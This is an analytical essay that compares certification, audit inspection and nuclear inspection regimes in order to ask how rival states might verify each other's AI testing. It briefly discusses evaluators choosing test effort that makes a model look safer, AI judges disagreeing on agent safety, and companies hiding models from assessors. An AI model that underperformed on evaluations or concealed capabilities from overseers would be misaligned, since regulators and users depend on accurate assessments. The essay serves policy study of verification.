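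### Rivals inside the arrangement, and China outside it

Some members have good reason to fear one another. Pakistan, represented by its Ministry of Defence, is committed to recognising certificates that India issues, and Greece is committed to recognising Turkey's.

The arrangement commits Pakistan to very little, although it appears to be mutual recognition between rivals. Recognising a certificate does not oblige anyone to buy the product. A member can also refuse a certificate if accepting it would conflict with its own laws, and the arrangement specifically mentions products that will protect classified information. Pakistan can therefore accept an Indian certificate for an office printer without having to accept one for a military network.

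A suspicious government might also look at who issues the certificates. The American certifying body is part of the Department of Defense and has its address at Fort Meade, where the National Security Agency has its headquarters. Spain's belongs to the national intelligence service. As with GCHQ and Huawei, a foreign buyer could not be sure that such an agency would report an exploitable flaw instead of using it.

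Neither China nor Russia is a member of the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, but China has adopted the Common Criteria as a national standard, GB/T 18336. Its laboratories can therefore use the same concepts and assurance levels as laboratories elsewhere. Chinese bodies run these evaluations, and members are not obliged to accept the results.

In the late 2000s, China planned to require Chinese certificates for 13 kinds of security product, including firewalls. American, European and Japanese officials objected, partly because they feared that foreign companies would have to reveal their source code to Chinese inspectors. China narrowed the rule to government purchases, and it took effect in May 2010. Six months later, Huawei gave British inspectors in Banbury access to its source code.

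China and the members of the arrangement have had a common standard for IT security for years, but they still do not accept each other's certificates. The American and Chinese governments may face a similar problem if they exchange methods for testing AI, which Bessent said he expected them to do.

Even member countries ask for more than a recognised certificate when the stakes are high. American agencies that run national security systems must generally buy commercial security products from a list kept by the American certifying body, which requires testing against protection profiles it has approved. A German certificate is not enough, even at a higher level, if the product was not tested against one of those profiles. Britain likewise did not rely only on the certificates that Huawei has for many of its products.

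### The seller writes the exam

Critics object that the seller has too much influence. It chooses the country, hires and pays the laboratory, writes the security target and decides which features to leave out of the evaluated configuration.

The best-known example is Windows 2000, which earned an EAL4 certificate in 2002. The computer scientist Jonathan Shapiro pointed out that the profile it met was meant for well-managed organisations whose users were not hostile and that needed protection mainly against casual or accidental breaches. Even if the laboratory did its work perfectly, a customer who connected the software to the internet, where many people are hostile, could easily misread what the certificate covered.

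Laboratories can also miss flaws. In 2017 researchers found one in security chips made by the German company Infineon. It let an attacker calculate some secret encryption keys from the matching public keys. Affected products had certificates at EAL5, well above the level that members generally recognise.

Jan Kallberg, a researcher on cyber conflict, raised a more political objection in 2012. He doubted that countries would keep trusting each other's certificates if their alliances changed, and noted that nobody controls how a company makes its product after certification. A government that relied on a friendly country's certificates would have to reconsider all of them if the two countries fell out, even though the products had not changed.

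The system does have safeguards. Unlike the pollution regulator in Gujarat, a certifying body follows each evaluation closely, and it can withdraw a laboratory's licence. Security targets are usually public, so a careful buyer can see what the seller left out. The collaborative profiles also leave the seller much less choice, because every maker of a given type of product has to pass the same tests. For an ordinary buyer, a certificate is much better evidence than the seller's advertising.

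Shared profiles would help a rival only if they covered what it feared. An expansionist developer would also want its AI agents to resist hijacking and keep passwords secret, so a profile that required only those things would not reassure a rival worried about expansion.

### Certificates for AI companies

AI companies can already get a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI, published in December 2023. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had one. The standard requires an organisation to set a policy, make particular people responsible for it, assess how its systems might affect others, and correct the problems it finds.

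The company chooses and pays a certification body and proposes which parts of its business the certificate will cover. Auditors read documents, interview staff and sample records, then normally return every year until the certificate expires after three years. They would check whether the company had a proper process for deciding to release a model that can break into networks, but they do not have to measure how well the model can do it. An operator that planned to attack a rival could still have an excellent process.

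A foreign reader can put some trust in the certificate because accreditation bodies check the certification bodies. Each country usually has an accreditation body, and these bodies assess one another under an agreement that the International Accreditation Forum set up. Both the American body, ANAB, and the Chinese one, CNAS, have signed the agreement for management system certification.

American and Chinese institutions therefore appear to have already agreed to rely on each other. But the agreement recognizes each standard separately, so a signature that covers quality management does not automatically cover AI. The agreement has probably survived political tension because so little depends on it. If a Chinese factory's quality certificate is worthless, an American customer gets some defective parts, but a government that wrongly trusted a certificate about an AI system built for attack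 could lose far more.

The European Union's AI Act normally requires assessment bodies to be established in a member state. Article 39 allows bodies from a country outside the Union to do the same work if that country has an agreement with the Union and the bodies meet equivalent requirements. The Union already has agreements of this kind with several countries, including one with the United States that covers telecoms equipment.

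The Act requires assessors to be independent of both the provider and its competitors. That makes sense for consumers, who do not want one company to sabotage another's product approval. But it would exclude the assessor a rival would trust most, one that works for the rival.

These assessors would review few of the systems that worry a rival. For most uses that the Act treats as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, providers assess their own systems. The most capable general-purpose models fall under separate rules, which the European Commission's AI Office enforces. The Act does not cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

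### Three institutes test the same model

Before governments can accept each other's AI tests, they need to know whether two competent testers would get the same result. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean AI institutes checked this with Llama-3.1 405B, a model whose weights Meta had published. They described the trial in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. The institutes used easy, public tests because they wanted to compare their methods rather than learn about the model.

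| Tester | School mathematics (% correct) | Reading comprehension (score out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2, corrected from 89.9 | 77.5 |
| Britain | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 |

In mathematics, Singapore at first found that the model got about 10% of the answers wrong, nearly three times the American figure. The institutes exchanged code and the model's answers and read them together. They traced the gap to differences in how long they let the model's answers run and how their software picked out the final answer. Once they corrected for these differences, the three results were within two percentage points of one another.

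The gap in reading comprehension arose instead because the three teams put different amounts of effort into getting the best out of the model, though none of them made a mistake. The British and Singaporean testers gave it simple instructions. The Americans told it to reason step by step and spent extra time improving their instructions, and it scored more than nine points higher in their testing than in the British testing.

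This would be awkward between rivals, because a national institute could make its own country's model look less dangerous without falsifying anything. It could give the model plain instructions, stop testing early and report the low score. The other side could discover this only by repeating the test or by studying the code and answers, as the three institutes did. Those institutes were cooperating, and anyone could download the model they tested. An American institute testing an unreleased American model would have much more to hide from a Chinese institute.

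Agreeing in advance on how much effort to put into testing would help. The institutes discussed registering their methods before testing, which would make it harder for a tester to choose a convenient method after seeing the results.

### More testers and harder tests

A second exercise, in February 2025, examined how well models keep to safety rules in different languages (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). The third and largest tested AI agents, which are harder to judge because they act as well as answer. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on work by institutes from eight countries and the European Commission.

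In one part, agents received 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were requests for help with fraud, and others tested whether the agent would leak private information. Singapore ran the main tests, and the other institutes translated tasks. Those institutes and two other AI models judged the agents' behaviour.

In UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the human and AI judges often disagreed about whether an agent had behaved safely, on average about 23% of the time for one AI judge and 28% for the other. The AI judges were usually more lenient than the humans, but stricter in Mandarin. People also disagreed with one another about borderline cases, such as whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name.

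Such disagreements would matter if a certificate depended on a pass mark. The larger of the two agents passed about 46% of its tasks on average, but a different judge could have changed that figure by many percentage points. Two governments that had agreed on the tasks would still need to agree on who decides what counts as a pass.

In the other part, the British, Australian and European testers gave two openly available models a set of hacking challenges. The teams all started with the same basic settings, then each varied different ones, such as the amount of text the model could produce. Most of these changes made little difference. The choice of challenges mattered most, and the models did far worse on the professional-level set than on the easier one.

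Chance also affected the scores. In the easier set of 79 challenges, there were 45 that one model solved in some attempts but failed in others. Two testers who each gave it a single attempt per challenge could therefore report noticeably different scores. Seah and colleagues found that making five attempts removed most of this uncertainty and that making ten reduced it only a little further.

UK AISI reports that the models also ran into faults in the testing environment on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. The tasks were still possible, so the scores may be too low.

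Even the institutes' own accounts of the exercise do not quite match. Seah and colleagues report that Model E did worse when the testers made its answers more random and that Model F was hardly affected. In UK AISI's summary, the two models are swapped. This is presumably a slip, but the institutes concealed the models' names, so an outside reader cannot rerun the test to check which version is right.

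### Who belongs to which club

The institutes' network has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. In December 2025 the members removed "safety" from the network's name and made the United Kingdom its coordinator, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The network finished its first guidance on good testing practice in July 2026, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Such guidance could eventually support mutual recognition, but so far the members have only tested together and shared their findings.

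That same month, China and 28 other countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organisation. ChinaTechNews' *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026) reports that the organisation had 38 members by mid-August. Its main concern is helping poorer countries develop and use AI, and it is not known to have a testing scheme.

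A few countries have ties to both sides. aicentral's *China Plants The Flag* names Kenya among the founders of the Chinese-led organisation, and Kenya also took part in the second and third joint tests. Malaysia, another founder, issues Common Criteria certificates that the United States recognises. Washington and Beijing might both accept a laboratory in such a country, at least for tests that do not require secrets from either. There may soon be fewer such countries. ChinaTechNews reports that Washington was drafting a letter to tell 35 governments that they could not belong to both sides.

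## American inspectors and China's audit firms

Under the Common Criteria, governments accept one another's certificates without inspecting the products themselves. China long wanted a similar arrangement with the United States for company accounts. Chinese rules said Chinese officials should do most of the on-site inspection of China's audit firms and foreign regulators should rely on the results, according to Davis Polk's *U.S. and Chinese regulators made progress on PCAOB oversight* (2022). The United States refused, and in 2022, after Congress threatened to bar about 200 Chinese companies from American stock markets, American inspectors began reading the audit firms' files themselves.

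### Why the files stayed closed

When a company sells shares in New York, an accounting firm checks its accounts and signs an opinion on them. The firm keeps working papers, which record what its staff examined, whom they asked and how they reached their conclusions. An American regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), inspects these firms. Congress created it in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Its inspectors select some of a firm's past audits and read the working papers to see whether the evidence supported the firm's opinion.

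Audit firms cannot choose a more lenient inspector. The PCAOB gets most of its money from a compulsory fee on listed companies and brokers, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock markets, approves its budget. The fee works rather like the central pool in Gujarat.

The PCAOB also inspects foreign firms that audit companies listed in the United States. Gensler (2022), then head of the SEC, wrote in *Statement by Chair Gensler on Agreement Governing Inspections and Investigations* that more than 50 jurisdictions had complied and only two, China and Hong Kong, had not.

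Chinese authorities relied on state-secrets laws to resist inspections, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2022). In 2009 the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) restricted foreign access to audit papers on national security grounds, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress* (2022). Some of the companies were state-owned, and an auditor's file on a state oil company might include its contracts, its largest customers and payments from ministries.

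The CSRC nevertheless insisted in August 2020 that China had never prohibited audit firms from giving papers to foreign regulators (CGTN, *China securities authority*, 2020). The PCAOB complained in a report, quoted in Flook's *PCAOB Issues Report on China, Hong Kong Determinations* (2021), that Chinese authorities demanded to review the papers first. An inspector who receives papers after such a review can't tell what the government took out.

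Secrecy law cannot fully explain China's refusal, because the PCAOB had reached agreements with more than 20 other foreign authorities, some with similar legal requirements. Sovereignty probably mattered too, because American officials wanted to question Chinese accountants and pass their answers to an American enforcement agency. The two sides signed a memorandum in 2013 and started a trial inspection programme in 2016, which soon stalled over access. Chinese companies went on selling shares in New York, so refusing did Beijing very little harm.

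### The threat of delisting

In April 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese café chain listed on Nasdaq, disclosed that senior staff had apparently invented a large part of its recent sales. The next month the Senate approved a bill to remove companies from American exchanges if the PCAOB could not inspect their auditors for three years in a row (Shen, 2020, *China urges frank dialogue on cross border audit reviews*). Senators had introduced the bill in 2019, before the scandal, but the scandal made the danger to American investors much easier to explain. The bill became law that December as the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act.

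Under the Act, the PCAOB decides whether a foreign government has prevented it from fully inspecting audit firms in its country. The SEC then identifies the companies that use those auditors, and must ban trading in the shares of any company it identifies three years in a row. The PCAOB made its first such finding against China and Hong Kong in December 2021, so a ban could take effect in 2024 at the earliest.

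The threat of a ban was hard to evade because a finding covers a whole jurisdiction, as the law firm Miller Canfield's *U.S. and China Sign Statement of Protocol on China-Based Audit Firms Inspection* (2022) points out. China could not keep one state company's audit file from inspectors without endangering every other company with a Chinese auditor. The Congressional Research Service valued those companies at about $1.3 trillion. The threat was also fairly believable because the Act required the SEC to impose the ban once the set number of years had passed. Without that requirement, China might have expected officials to back down, since a ban would hurt the Americans who owned the shares.

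The Congressional Research Service thought the Act had probably prompted China to negotiate. The timing supports this, since nearly 20 years of American requests had achieved little, but the two sides reached an agreement eight months after the first finding.

### One agreement, two descriptions

The PCAOB, the CSRC and China's finance ministry signed the agreement on 26 August 2022. They did not publish it, reportedly at China's request, and the two sides described it differently.

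| Subject | American description | Chinese description |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing firms and audits to inspect | The PCAOB alone decides | The two sides communicate thoroughly when planning inspections |
| Working papers | Complete, with nothing blacked out | Chinese officials obtain the papers and hand them over |
| Sensitive data, such as personal details | Inspectors may have to view these on a "view only" basis, but can keep what they need to support a finding | The two sides agree on how to use and protect them |
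| Interviews with audit staff | The PCAOB questions them directly and makes its own transcripts | Chinese officials take part and assist |
| Sending information to the SEC | No restrictions | Chinese data laws apply |

The first row matters most. If Chinese officials could influence the selection, they could steer inspectors away from files the officials cared about. If they learned of the selection early, an audit firm would have time to clean up its files. The "view only" clause was a compromise the PCAOB had already used elsewhere. It let China limit the copying of personal data while still allowing the Americans to say they had seen everything.

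Having Chinese officials at the interviews is more worrying, because an accountant might hesitate to admit in front of them that a state-owned client had pressed her to approve its figures. But the inspectors would also have the working papers, which she wrote before she knew an American would read them.

Davis Polk also noted that the Chinese rules then in draft made listed companies mainly responsible for protecting sensitive information, so a company might decide that something was a state secret and withhold it from its auditor. The American inspectors could then receive the auditor's complete, unredacted file without the secret in it. A good auditor should refuse to approve figures she cannot check. If she approved them anyway, an inspector might notice the gap but would not learn what was missing.

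The Chinese side also stressed reciprocity. According to the China Justice Observer's *China and US sign audit oversight cooperation agreement*, each country's regulators may inspect relevant audit firms in the other's territory. Hardly any American companies sell shares in mainland China, so this right is worth much less to China than to the United States.

### Nine weeks in Hong Kong

The PCAOB treated the first round of inspections as a test of China as well as of the auditors. It sent more than 30 staff to Hong Kong from September to November, according to its *FACT SHEET* (2022). Quartz's *The US accounting watchdog's milestone ends uncertainty* (2022) reports that the team was over twice the usual size and stayed about three weeks longer.

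The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspected two firms, KPMG Huazhen in mainland China and PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) in Hong Kong. It told neither the firms nor the Chinese authorities of its choice until the agreement was signed. It started with five audits, added two in which the firms had assisted another auditor, and added an eighth after one firm disclosed new information on the first day. It also asked for documents in two batches, partly to see whether China would meet the deadlines.

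The PCAOB deliberately looked for the kinds of audit that China had blocked before, including those of large state-owned companies. This was sensible because a random selection could have missed obstruction. Suppose, for illustration, that one audit in ten is sensitive and that an obstructive government would block only those. If inspectors chose eight audits at random, there would be a 43% chance that none was sensitive and the government appeared fully cooperative. A clean round would have a likelihood ratio of only about 2.3 in favour of real cooperation. If all eight were sensitive, the obstructive government could pass only by changing its behaviour for the test.

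It is less clear how sensitive the files were. In September 2022 the Congressional Research Service wrote that the first batch included no state-owned firms managed by the central government. The PCAOB may have meant other kinds of state-owned companies, or it may have added some later. CFO Dive reported that the PCAOB did not name the eight companies, so outsiders cannot check.

On 15 December 2022 the PCAOB announced that it had received every document and interview it requested, and withdrew its finding against China. Gensler said the agreement had worked "at least in 2022", in a statement reproduced by CCH (2022). China's regulator welcomed the decision and said the PCAOB had based it on "professional and regulatory considerations", according to Xinhua (2022).

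In its inspection reports, the PCAOB (2023) found serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits, all four at KPMG Huazhen and three of four at PwC. In each of the seven, inspectors thought the firm had signed its opinion on the accounts or on the company's financial controls without enough evidence. Compliance Week's *PCAOB finds ‘unacceptable’ deficiency rates in first China/Hong Kong inspections* mentions revenue as one of the problem areas at KPMG.

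An auditor can approve a correct number without checking it properly, so the seven companies' accounts were not necessarily false. The PCAOB looks for difficult and risky cases, so the figure does not show that seven-eighths of all Chinese audits were bad. The PCAOB said the results resembled those of first inspections in other countries.

These poor results did not restart the countdown to delisting. The Act punishes a country for keeping inspectors out, but sets no automatic penalty for what they find. Audit firms also get a year to fix weaknesses in their quality control before the PCAOB publishes them. China might have been less willing to let inspectors see the files if every bad audit had brought a trading ban closer.

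### Why giving in reveals little

The inspections China agreed to under threat made its audit firms easier to judge, but its agreement revealed little about its own intentions. A simplified example shows why. Suppose an innocent organisation would lose 2 units from an inspection, mainly in commercial secrets, and a guilty one would lose 6, because inspectors might discover what it had done. Each lets inspectors in only if it would lose more by refusing.

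| Penalty for refusing | Who lets inspectors in | What the rival learns from the decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neither | Nothing, since both refuse |
| 4 | Only the innocent one | Which one is innocent, before the inspection begins |
| 8 | Both | Nothing until the inspectors have done their work |

A heavy penalty therefore makes everything depend on the inspection. That suits a rival whose inspectors are good at finding what it fears, but a moderate penalty would be more useful if they are likely to miss it. In practice, nobody knows the costs well enough to set the right penalty.

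For most of the companies, the threatened trading ban resembled the case in the bottom row of the table. But five of China's largest state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, left the New York Stock Exchange during the dispute. They may have wanted to save the expense of a listing or to keep their files away from American inspectors. The most a company could lose from the ban was the value of its American listing, and the companies with the most sensitive files could avoid future inspections by delisting.

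Congress kept up the pressure on China even after the PCAOB had confirmed full access, because American officials now believed that China would open the files under pressure rather than out of goodwill. Later in December 2022, a new law cut the countdown from three years to two, which the PCAOB said gave it important leverage.

### The inspectors in 2026

The agreement was still working four years later, at least by official accounts. In October 2026 the PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in China, watching inspections in Shanghai and meeting the head of the CSRC in Beijing. China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026) calls this the first visit by a PCAOB head and says it came as Washington was examining the agreement more closely. The Shanghai inspections suggest that China no longer confines American inspectors to Hong Kong. The PCAOB's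 undated notice *Board Determinations Under the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act* lists no findings in effect against any country. The PCAOB must consider at least once a year whether to make such a finding.

The PCAOB has changed considerably. In January 2026 the SEC cut the board's budget by 9.4% to $362.1 million, and Newsfile's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget and Accounting Support Fee* (2026) quotes the SEC's chairman on the need to avoid excessive burdens on business. Logothetis, who took over the PCAOB early in the year, had spent four decades at the accounting firm Ernst & Young, according to Dnews' *U.S. Audit Regulator Jim Logothetis Heads to Athens* (2026). In June he outlined an overhaul of inspections. The same day the PCAOB proposed to stop requiring the largest audit firms to hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality control, according to Corso's *PCAOB Eyes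 Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* (2026).

In November the PCAOB divided its enforcement staff into five units. *What PCAOB Division Reorganization Means For Enforcement* (Ceresney, June and Flinn, 2026) lists an International Unit and a Super Intelligence Unit among them. The PCAOB's legal job is to oversee the auditing of accounts, so the second unit's name is no reason to expect that unit to inspect AI models.

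None of this proves that inspections in China have become softer. But the penalty depends on the PCAOB's willingness to announce that China has blocked its inspections. If the PCAOB became reluctant to upset businesses or disrupt a trade deal, the absence of such a finding would be weaker evidence that it has full access.

### Reading an AI assessor's files

PCAOB inspectors examined the auditors of Chinese companies and did not go through Alibaba's warehouses or question its managers. This required far fewer visits, because some 30 firms audited about 200 companies, and the first two firms inspected covered 40% of the market by value. It was also easier for Beijing to accept, because the CSRC could say that the Americans were supervising accountants and leaving Chinese companies alone.

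Two rival states could inspect each other's AI assessors in the same way. Chinese inspectors would pick some of METR's or Apollo Research's assessments of American companies and read the records behind them. American inspectors would do the same with the Shanghai AI Laboratory's assessments. Both would check which tests the assessors ran, what they asked to see, what the company refused, and whether anyone softened the conclusions.

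A rival that had read the auditor's files would have less reason to suspect that the auditor passes everyone, so it could give a pass more weight without access to the model.

The first obstacle to a similar scheme for AI is finding an effective penalty. America had one for audit inspections because Chinese companies wanted to sell shares there and it could stop them. Chinese AI companies also want American chips and customers, but Washington already restricts the chips, so threatening to withhold them gives the companies no reason to open their files. Offering to relax the restrictions in return for inspections might work better. Beijing has less to threaten with, because the leading American AI companies do little business in China. A market ban would not affect a military AI programme, which has no sales to lose. It could stay out of the scheme without giving anything up, whereas PetroChina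 at least had to give up its American listing.

Inspectors would also need standards to judge the files against. A PCAOB inspector compares an audit with written standards, and if the auditor never checked that a large sale took place, an American and a Chinese accountant can probably agree that the evidence is missing. AI assessors have no settled standards. The American and British institutes tested the same model and got scores nine points apart, though neither made a mistake, and an inspector who wanted to find fault could call almost any test too easy. Rivals might have to start with a simpler requirement, such as a rule that assessors record every request and every refusal, so that an inspector can at least compare the published report with what happened.

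Confidential information would be harder to protect than it was in Hong Kong. An auditor's file on Alibaba may reveal its profit margins, but a reader could not use them to copy the company. An assessor's file on a leading AI model might describe how the company trained it, or contain working instructions for breaking into a network. "View only" access protects a list of customers' names because an inspector won't memorise thousands of them, but it protects a training method much less because an expert may need to read it only once.

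The two sides could divide the files. Inspectors from the rival might see the assessor's requests, working hours, internal disagreements and draft conclusions, while the company withheld training methods and the details of attacks. That would be enough to catch many lenient assessors, but the company would be tempted to classify embarrassing material as a training method.

Even complete files would cover only what the assessor knew about, so they would not reveal a model the company had hidden.

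## Nuclear inspectors in Iraq: undeclared sites and spying

In 1991 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, learned that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme for years while passing the agency's inspections. The UN Security Council then gave inspectors in Iraq far wider powers, and they found most of what Iraq had hidden. American intelligence agencies used the same access to spy on Iraq's army.

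### How Iraq passed its inspections

Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1970s, promising not to build nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA inspections, known as safeguards. Under these safeguards, a state reported what nuclear material it held and where, and recorded any that entered or left each site. Inspectors compared the records with the reports and took their own measurements at agreed points. If a plant started the year with 100 kg of uranium, received 20 kg and shipped 30 kg, it should have had 90 kg left. If inspectors found 88 kg, they had to work out whether the missing 2 kg was a measurement error or a theft.

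This method can catch a state that takes uranium from a declared store, but not one that uses uranium it never declared. Before the Gulf War, the IAEA knew only what it had learned from twice-yearly inspections of the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad, according to Thome (1992), who helped plan the later inspections. The British minister Douglas Hogg told Parliament that the agency's reports had shown no significant diversion of material under safeguards (Hansard, 1991). Those reports could have been correct even while the weapons programme went on elsewhere.

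Iraq did much of its secret nuclear work in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha itself, according to *Timeline Iraq* (Baute, 2004), an account by the head of the IAEA's Iraq office. Even after losing the war, Iraq tried to keep the programme hidden. In April 1991 it declared 23 buildings at Tuwaitha but left out its uranium enrichment plants at Al Tarmiya and Al Sharqat and its weapons centre at Al Atheer, according to a history published by FAS, an American scientists' organisation.

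Inspecting only declared sites can also push cheating states towards undeclared ones. Suppose honest states always pass, half of cheating states divert declared material, and the other half build secret plants. Suppose also that inspectors catch 90% of the diverters but none of the secret plants. A cheating state then passes 55% of the time, so an honest state is about 1.8 times as likely to pass. Once cheating states notice where inspectors look, all of them will build secret plants and pass, so a pass will no longer be evidence of honesty. The inspections still make cheating more expensive, since building a secret enrichment plant costs far more than diverting declared material.

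### Correct but incomplete

A declaration is correct if everything in it is accurate, and complete if it includes everything the state had to declare. Iraq's accounts of its declared material could be correct even though its declaration was badly incomplete.

The IAEA already had a legal right to look beyond the sites Iraq declared. Iraq's agreement covered all its nuclear material, and the diplomats who drafted the standard text had rejected a proposal to limit inspections to whatever a state reported. The agency could also request a special inspection of an undeclared site. In practice, it had spent 20 years checking declared sites. Baute blames a general assumption that countries that had signed the treaty would keep their promises.

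After the war, inspectors in Iraq could go anywhere at any time. They arrived unannounced and wiped surfaces to collect microscopic particles that could show what people had been making there. By the summer of 1991, Iraq had begun to admit parts of the programme. It disclosed more in August 1995, after Hussein Kamel, who had supervised its weapons programmes, left the country and seemed likely to reveal the information himself.

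Other countries had not lost a war and would not accept the inspection powers imposed on Iraq. In 1992 inspectors found signs that North Korea's declaration was incomplete. The IAEA then asked to take samples at two undeclared sites it had identified from another country's satellite pictures. North Korea refused, and in April 1993 the IAEA's board decided to report it to the Security Council.

In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, a further agreement that states can choose to sign. It requires a state to provide much more information about its nuclear industry and gives inspectors more routine access to places beyond the usual inspection points. Inspectors may not "mechanistically or systematically" check all this information, according to the text quoted in *A Retrospective of INFCIRCs 153 and 540*, a training resource from the American national laboratory PNNL. But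 they can visit selected locations to make sure nothing is missing.

Baute thinks these powers would have prevented most of the secret work at Tuwaitha. This is plausible, because inspectors were already visiting the site and could have asked to see the building next door. A secret plant in the desert would be much harder to find without a tip. The IAEA therefore never promises certainty. It concludes that a country has no undeclared nuclear material only if the protocol is in force there.

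Inspectors cannot search a whole country, so they need information about where to look. Much of it comes from governments with satellites and spies, and these governments have their own reasons for wanting inspectors to visit particular places.

### Inspectors on loan

The Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) in 1991 to eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. UNSCOM depended heavily on such governments. According to the United Nations (2000), they lent it most of its staff and paid their salaries. They also supplied much of its equipment.

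Amorim (1999), in *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels*, reported that UNSCOM had accounted for 817 of Iraq's 819 imported long-range missiles and had supervised or confirmed the elimination of over 88,000 chemical munitions. UNSCOM also uncovered a biological weapons programme whose full extent Iraq had concealed until 1995.

From early 1999, American newspapers reported that the United States had been eavesdropping through UNSCOM. They described two main operations.

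| | Radio scanners | Hidden antennas |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Inspectors carried commercial scanners around Iraq | Technicians built antennas into UNSCOM's camera network |
| Target | Radio messages of the Iraqi units hiding weapons from inspectors | Ordinary military messages between commanders and their forces |
| Did UNSCOM's leaders know? | Yes | They denied it |
| American government's response | Confirmed it | Refused to confirm or deny it |

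The scanners were relevant to UNSCOM's work because inspectors wanted to know what Iraq was moving before they arrived. Time reported that the inspector Scott Ritter had persuaded Israeli intelligence to supply the scanners. Israel's help may have been useful, but it was unlikely to reassure Iraq.

The second operation is more troubling. UNSCOM had cameras at more than 300 Iraqi sites, and inspectors used to drive out to collect the tapes. In March 1996, with Iraq's consent, UNSCOM began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations. Gellman (1999) reported in the Washington Post that the American technicians who installed the system were intelligence operatives who hid antennas in the stations to intercept Iraqi military communications. One UNSCOM inspector said the commission had no interest in Iraqi troop rotations.

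Gellman relied on documents and unnamed officials. Rolf Ekeus, who led UNSCOM until 1997, did not believe the story, because Iraqi technicians often took the relay stations apart and should have noticed anything odd. His successor, Richard Butler, reportedly said that if it was true, he and Ekeus had been "played for suckers". Vest and Madsen (1999) noted that earlier press accounts disagreed about which American agencies were involved and what devices they used. The scanner operation is therefore much better established than the hidden antennas.

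American officials told Gellman they had considered that the spying could discredit arms inspections, but thought discovery unlikely and the information worth the risk. According to his sources, an Iranian agent in Baghdad noticed encrypted transmissions and guessed that Americans were spying from the UN's offices. British intelligence intercepted the agent's message and asked the Americans to explain it, but they did not.

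Iraq had long accused UNSCOM of spying, while UNSCOM and the United States said that Iraq's concealment made intrusive inspections necessary. Gellman concluded that both sides had been right. Iraq had already banned inspectors after American and British air strikes in December 1998, but the newspaper reports gave it a respectable argument for keeping the ban. Russia wanted to abolish UNSCOM, and in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, Springer expected the spying charges to strengthen that position in the Security Council.

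In December 1999 the Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). The United Nations would employ and pay most of the new inspectors and recruit them from as many countries as possible. They could not take instructions from any government. The commission could use experts paid by someone else only in special circumstances and with its chairman's approval.

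These rules made inspectors less dependent on their governments, but a spy could still be hired on a UN contract. Inspectors also still needed foreign intelligence and specialised equipment. When rivals openly send inspectors to each other, as Argentina and Brazil do, the host at least knows whom the inspectors work for.

### Right about Iraq, but not believed

By March 1999 a UN panel under the Brazilian diplomat Celso Amorim had concluded that "the bulk of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes has been eliminated". It also listed some gaps. For example, Iraq said it had lost 550 artillery shells filled with mustard gas, and inspectors could not account for 500 bombs designed for chemical or biological weapons.

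Iraq was partly to blame for the gaps. In the summer of 1991 it secretly destroyed weapons, equipment and documents instead of handing them over. When it later wanted to prove they were gone, inspectors had to dig up the remains in the desert. For some missile parts, they could only compare the weight of the missing engine components with that of the scrap metal Iraq showed them. An AI company that secretly deleted a forbidden model could have the same trouble proving it had kept no copy.

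Inspectors returned in November 2002, after almost four years away. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, told the Security Council that they had found no evidence or plausible indication that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme, but that they needed more time to finish their investigations. The inspectors had carried out 247 inspections at 147 sites, according to a Newsweek column reprinted with Baute's article. Later that month they had to leave because the United States and its allies were about to invade.

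The Americans then searched Iraq themselves. The inspectors' nuclear assessment had been right, and David Kay, who led the search, admitted in 2004 that "we were all wrong" about Iraq's weapons.

Baute thinks the IAEA should have publicised its work better. By 2002 many of the officials who had read its earlier reports had changed jobs, and during the years without inspections their successors had heard mainly from defectors and pessimistic analysts. Better publicity might have helped, but Baute was defending his own office's record, and the US government knew ElBaradei's conclusion.

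An honest reader could also have remained suspicious. Suppose an official thought there was a 90% chance that Iraq had restarted its programme, and that inspectors would have found signs of it 70% of the time. Finding nothing would have reduced the official's estimate only to about 73%. Reducing it to 10% would have required evidence 81 times as likely if Iraq had not restarted the programme as if it had. These figures are illustrative, but Iraq had deceived inspectors for years, which gave officials good reason to start out suspicious.

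Even strong evidence might not have prevented the war. Amorim's panel accepted that inspectors could never remove all uncertainty about objects that are easy to hide, and left governments to decide how much to tolerate. If American leaders would tolerate none, or wanted to remove Saddam Hussein whatever weapons he had, no inspection could have satisfied them.

### Iran's right to refuse inspectors

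A state under ordinary IAEA safeguards can object to any inspector, before or after the agency appoints them, without having to prove that the inspector did anything wrong. The agency must then propose someone else, but it can take the matter to its board if repeated refusals obstruct its work.

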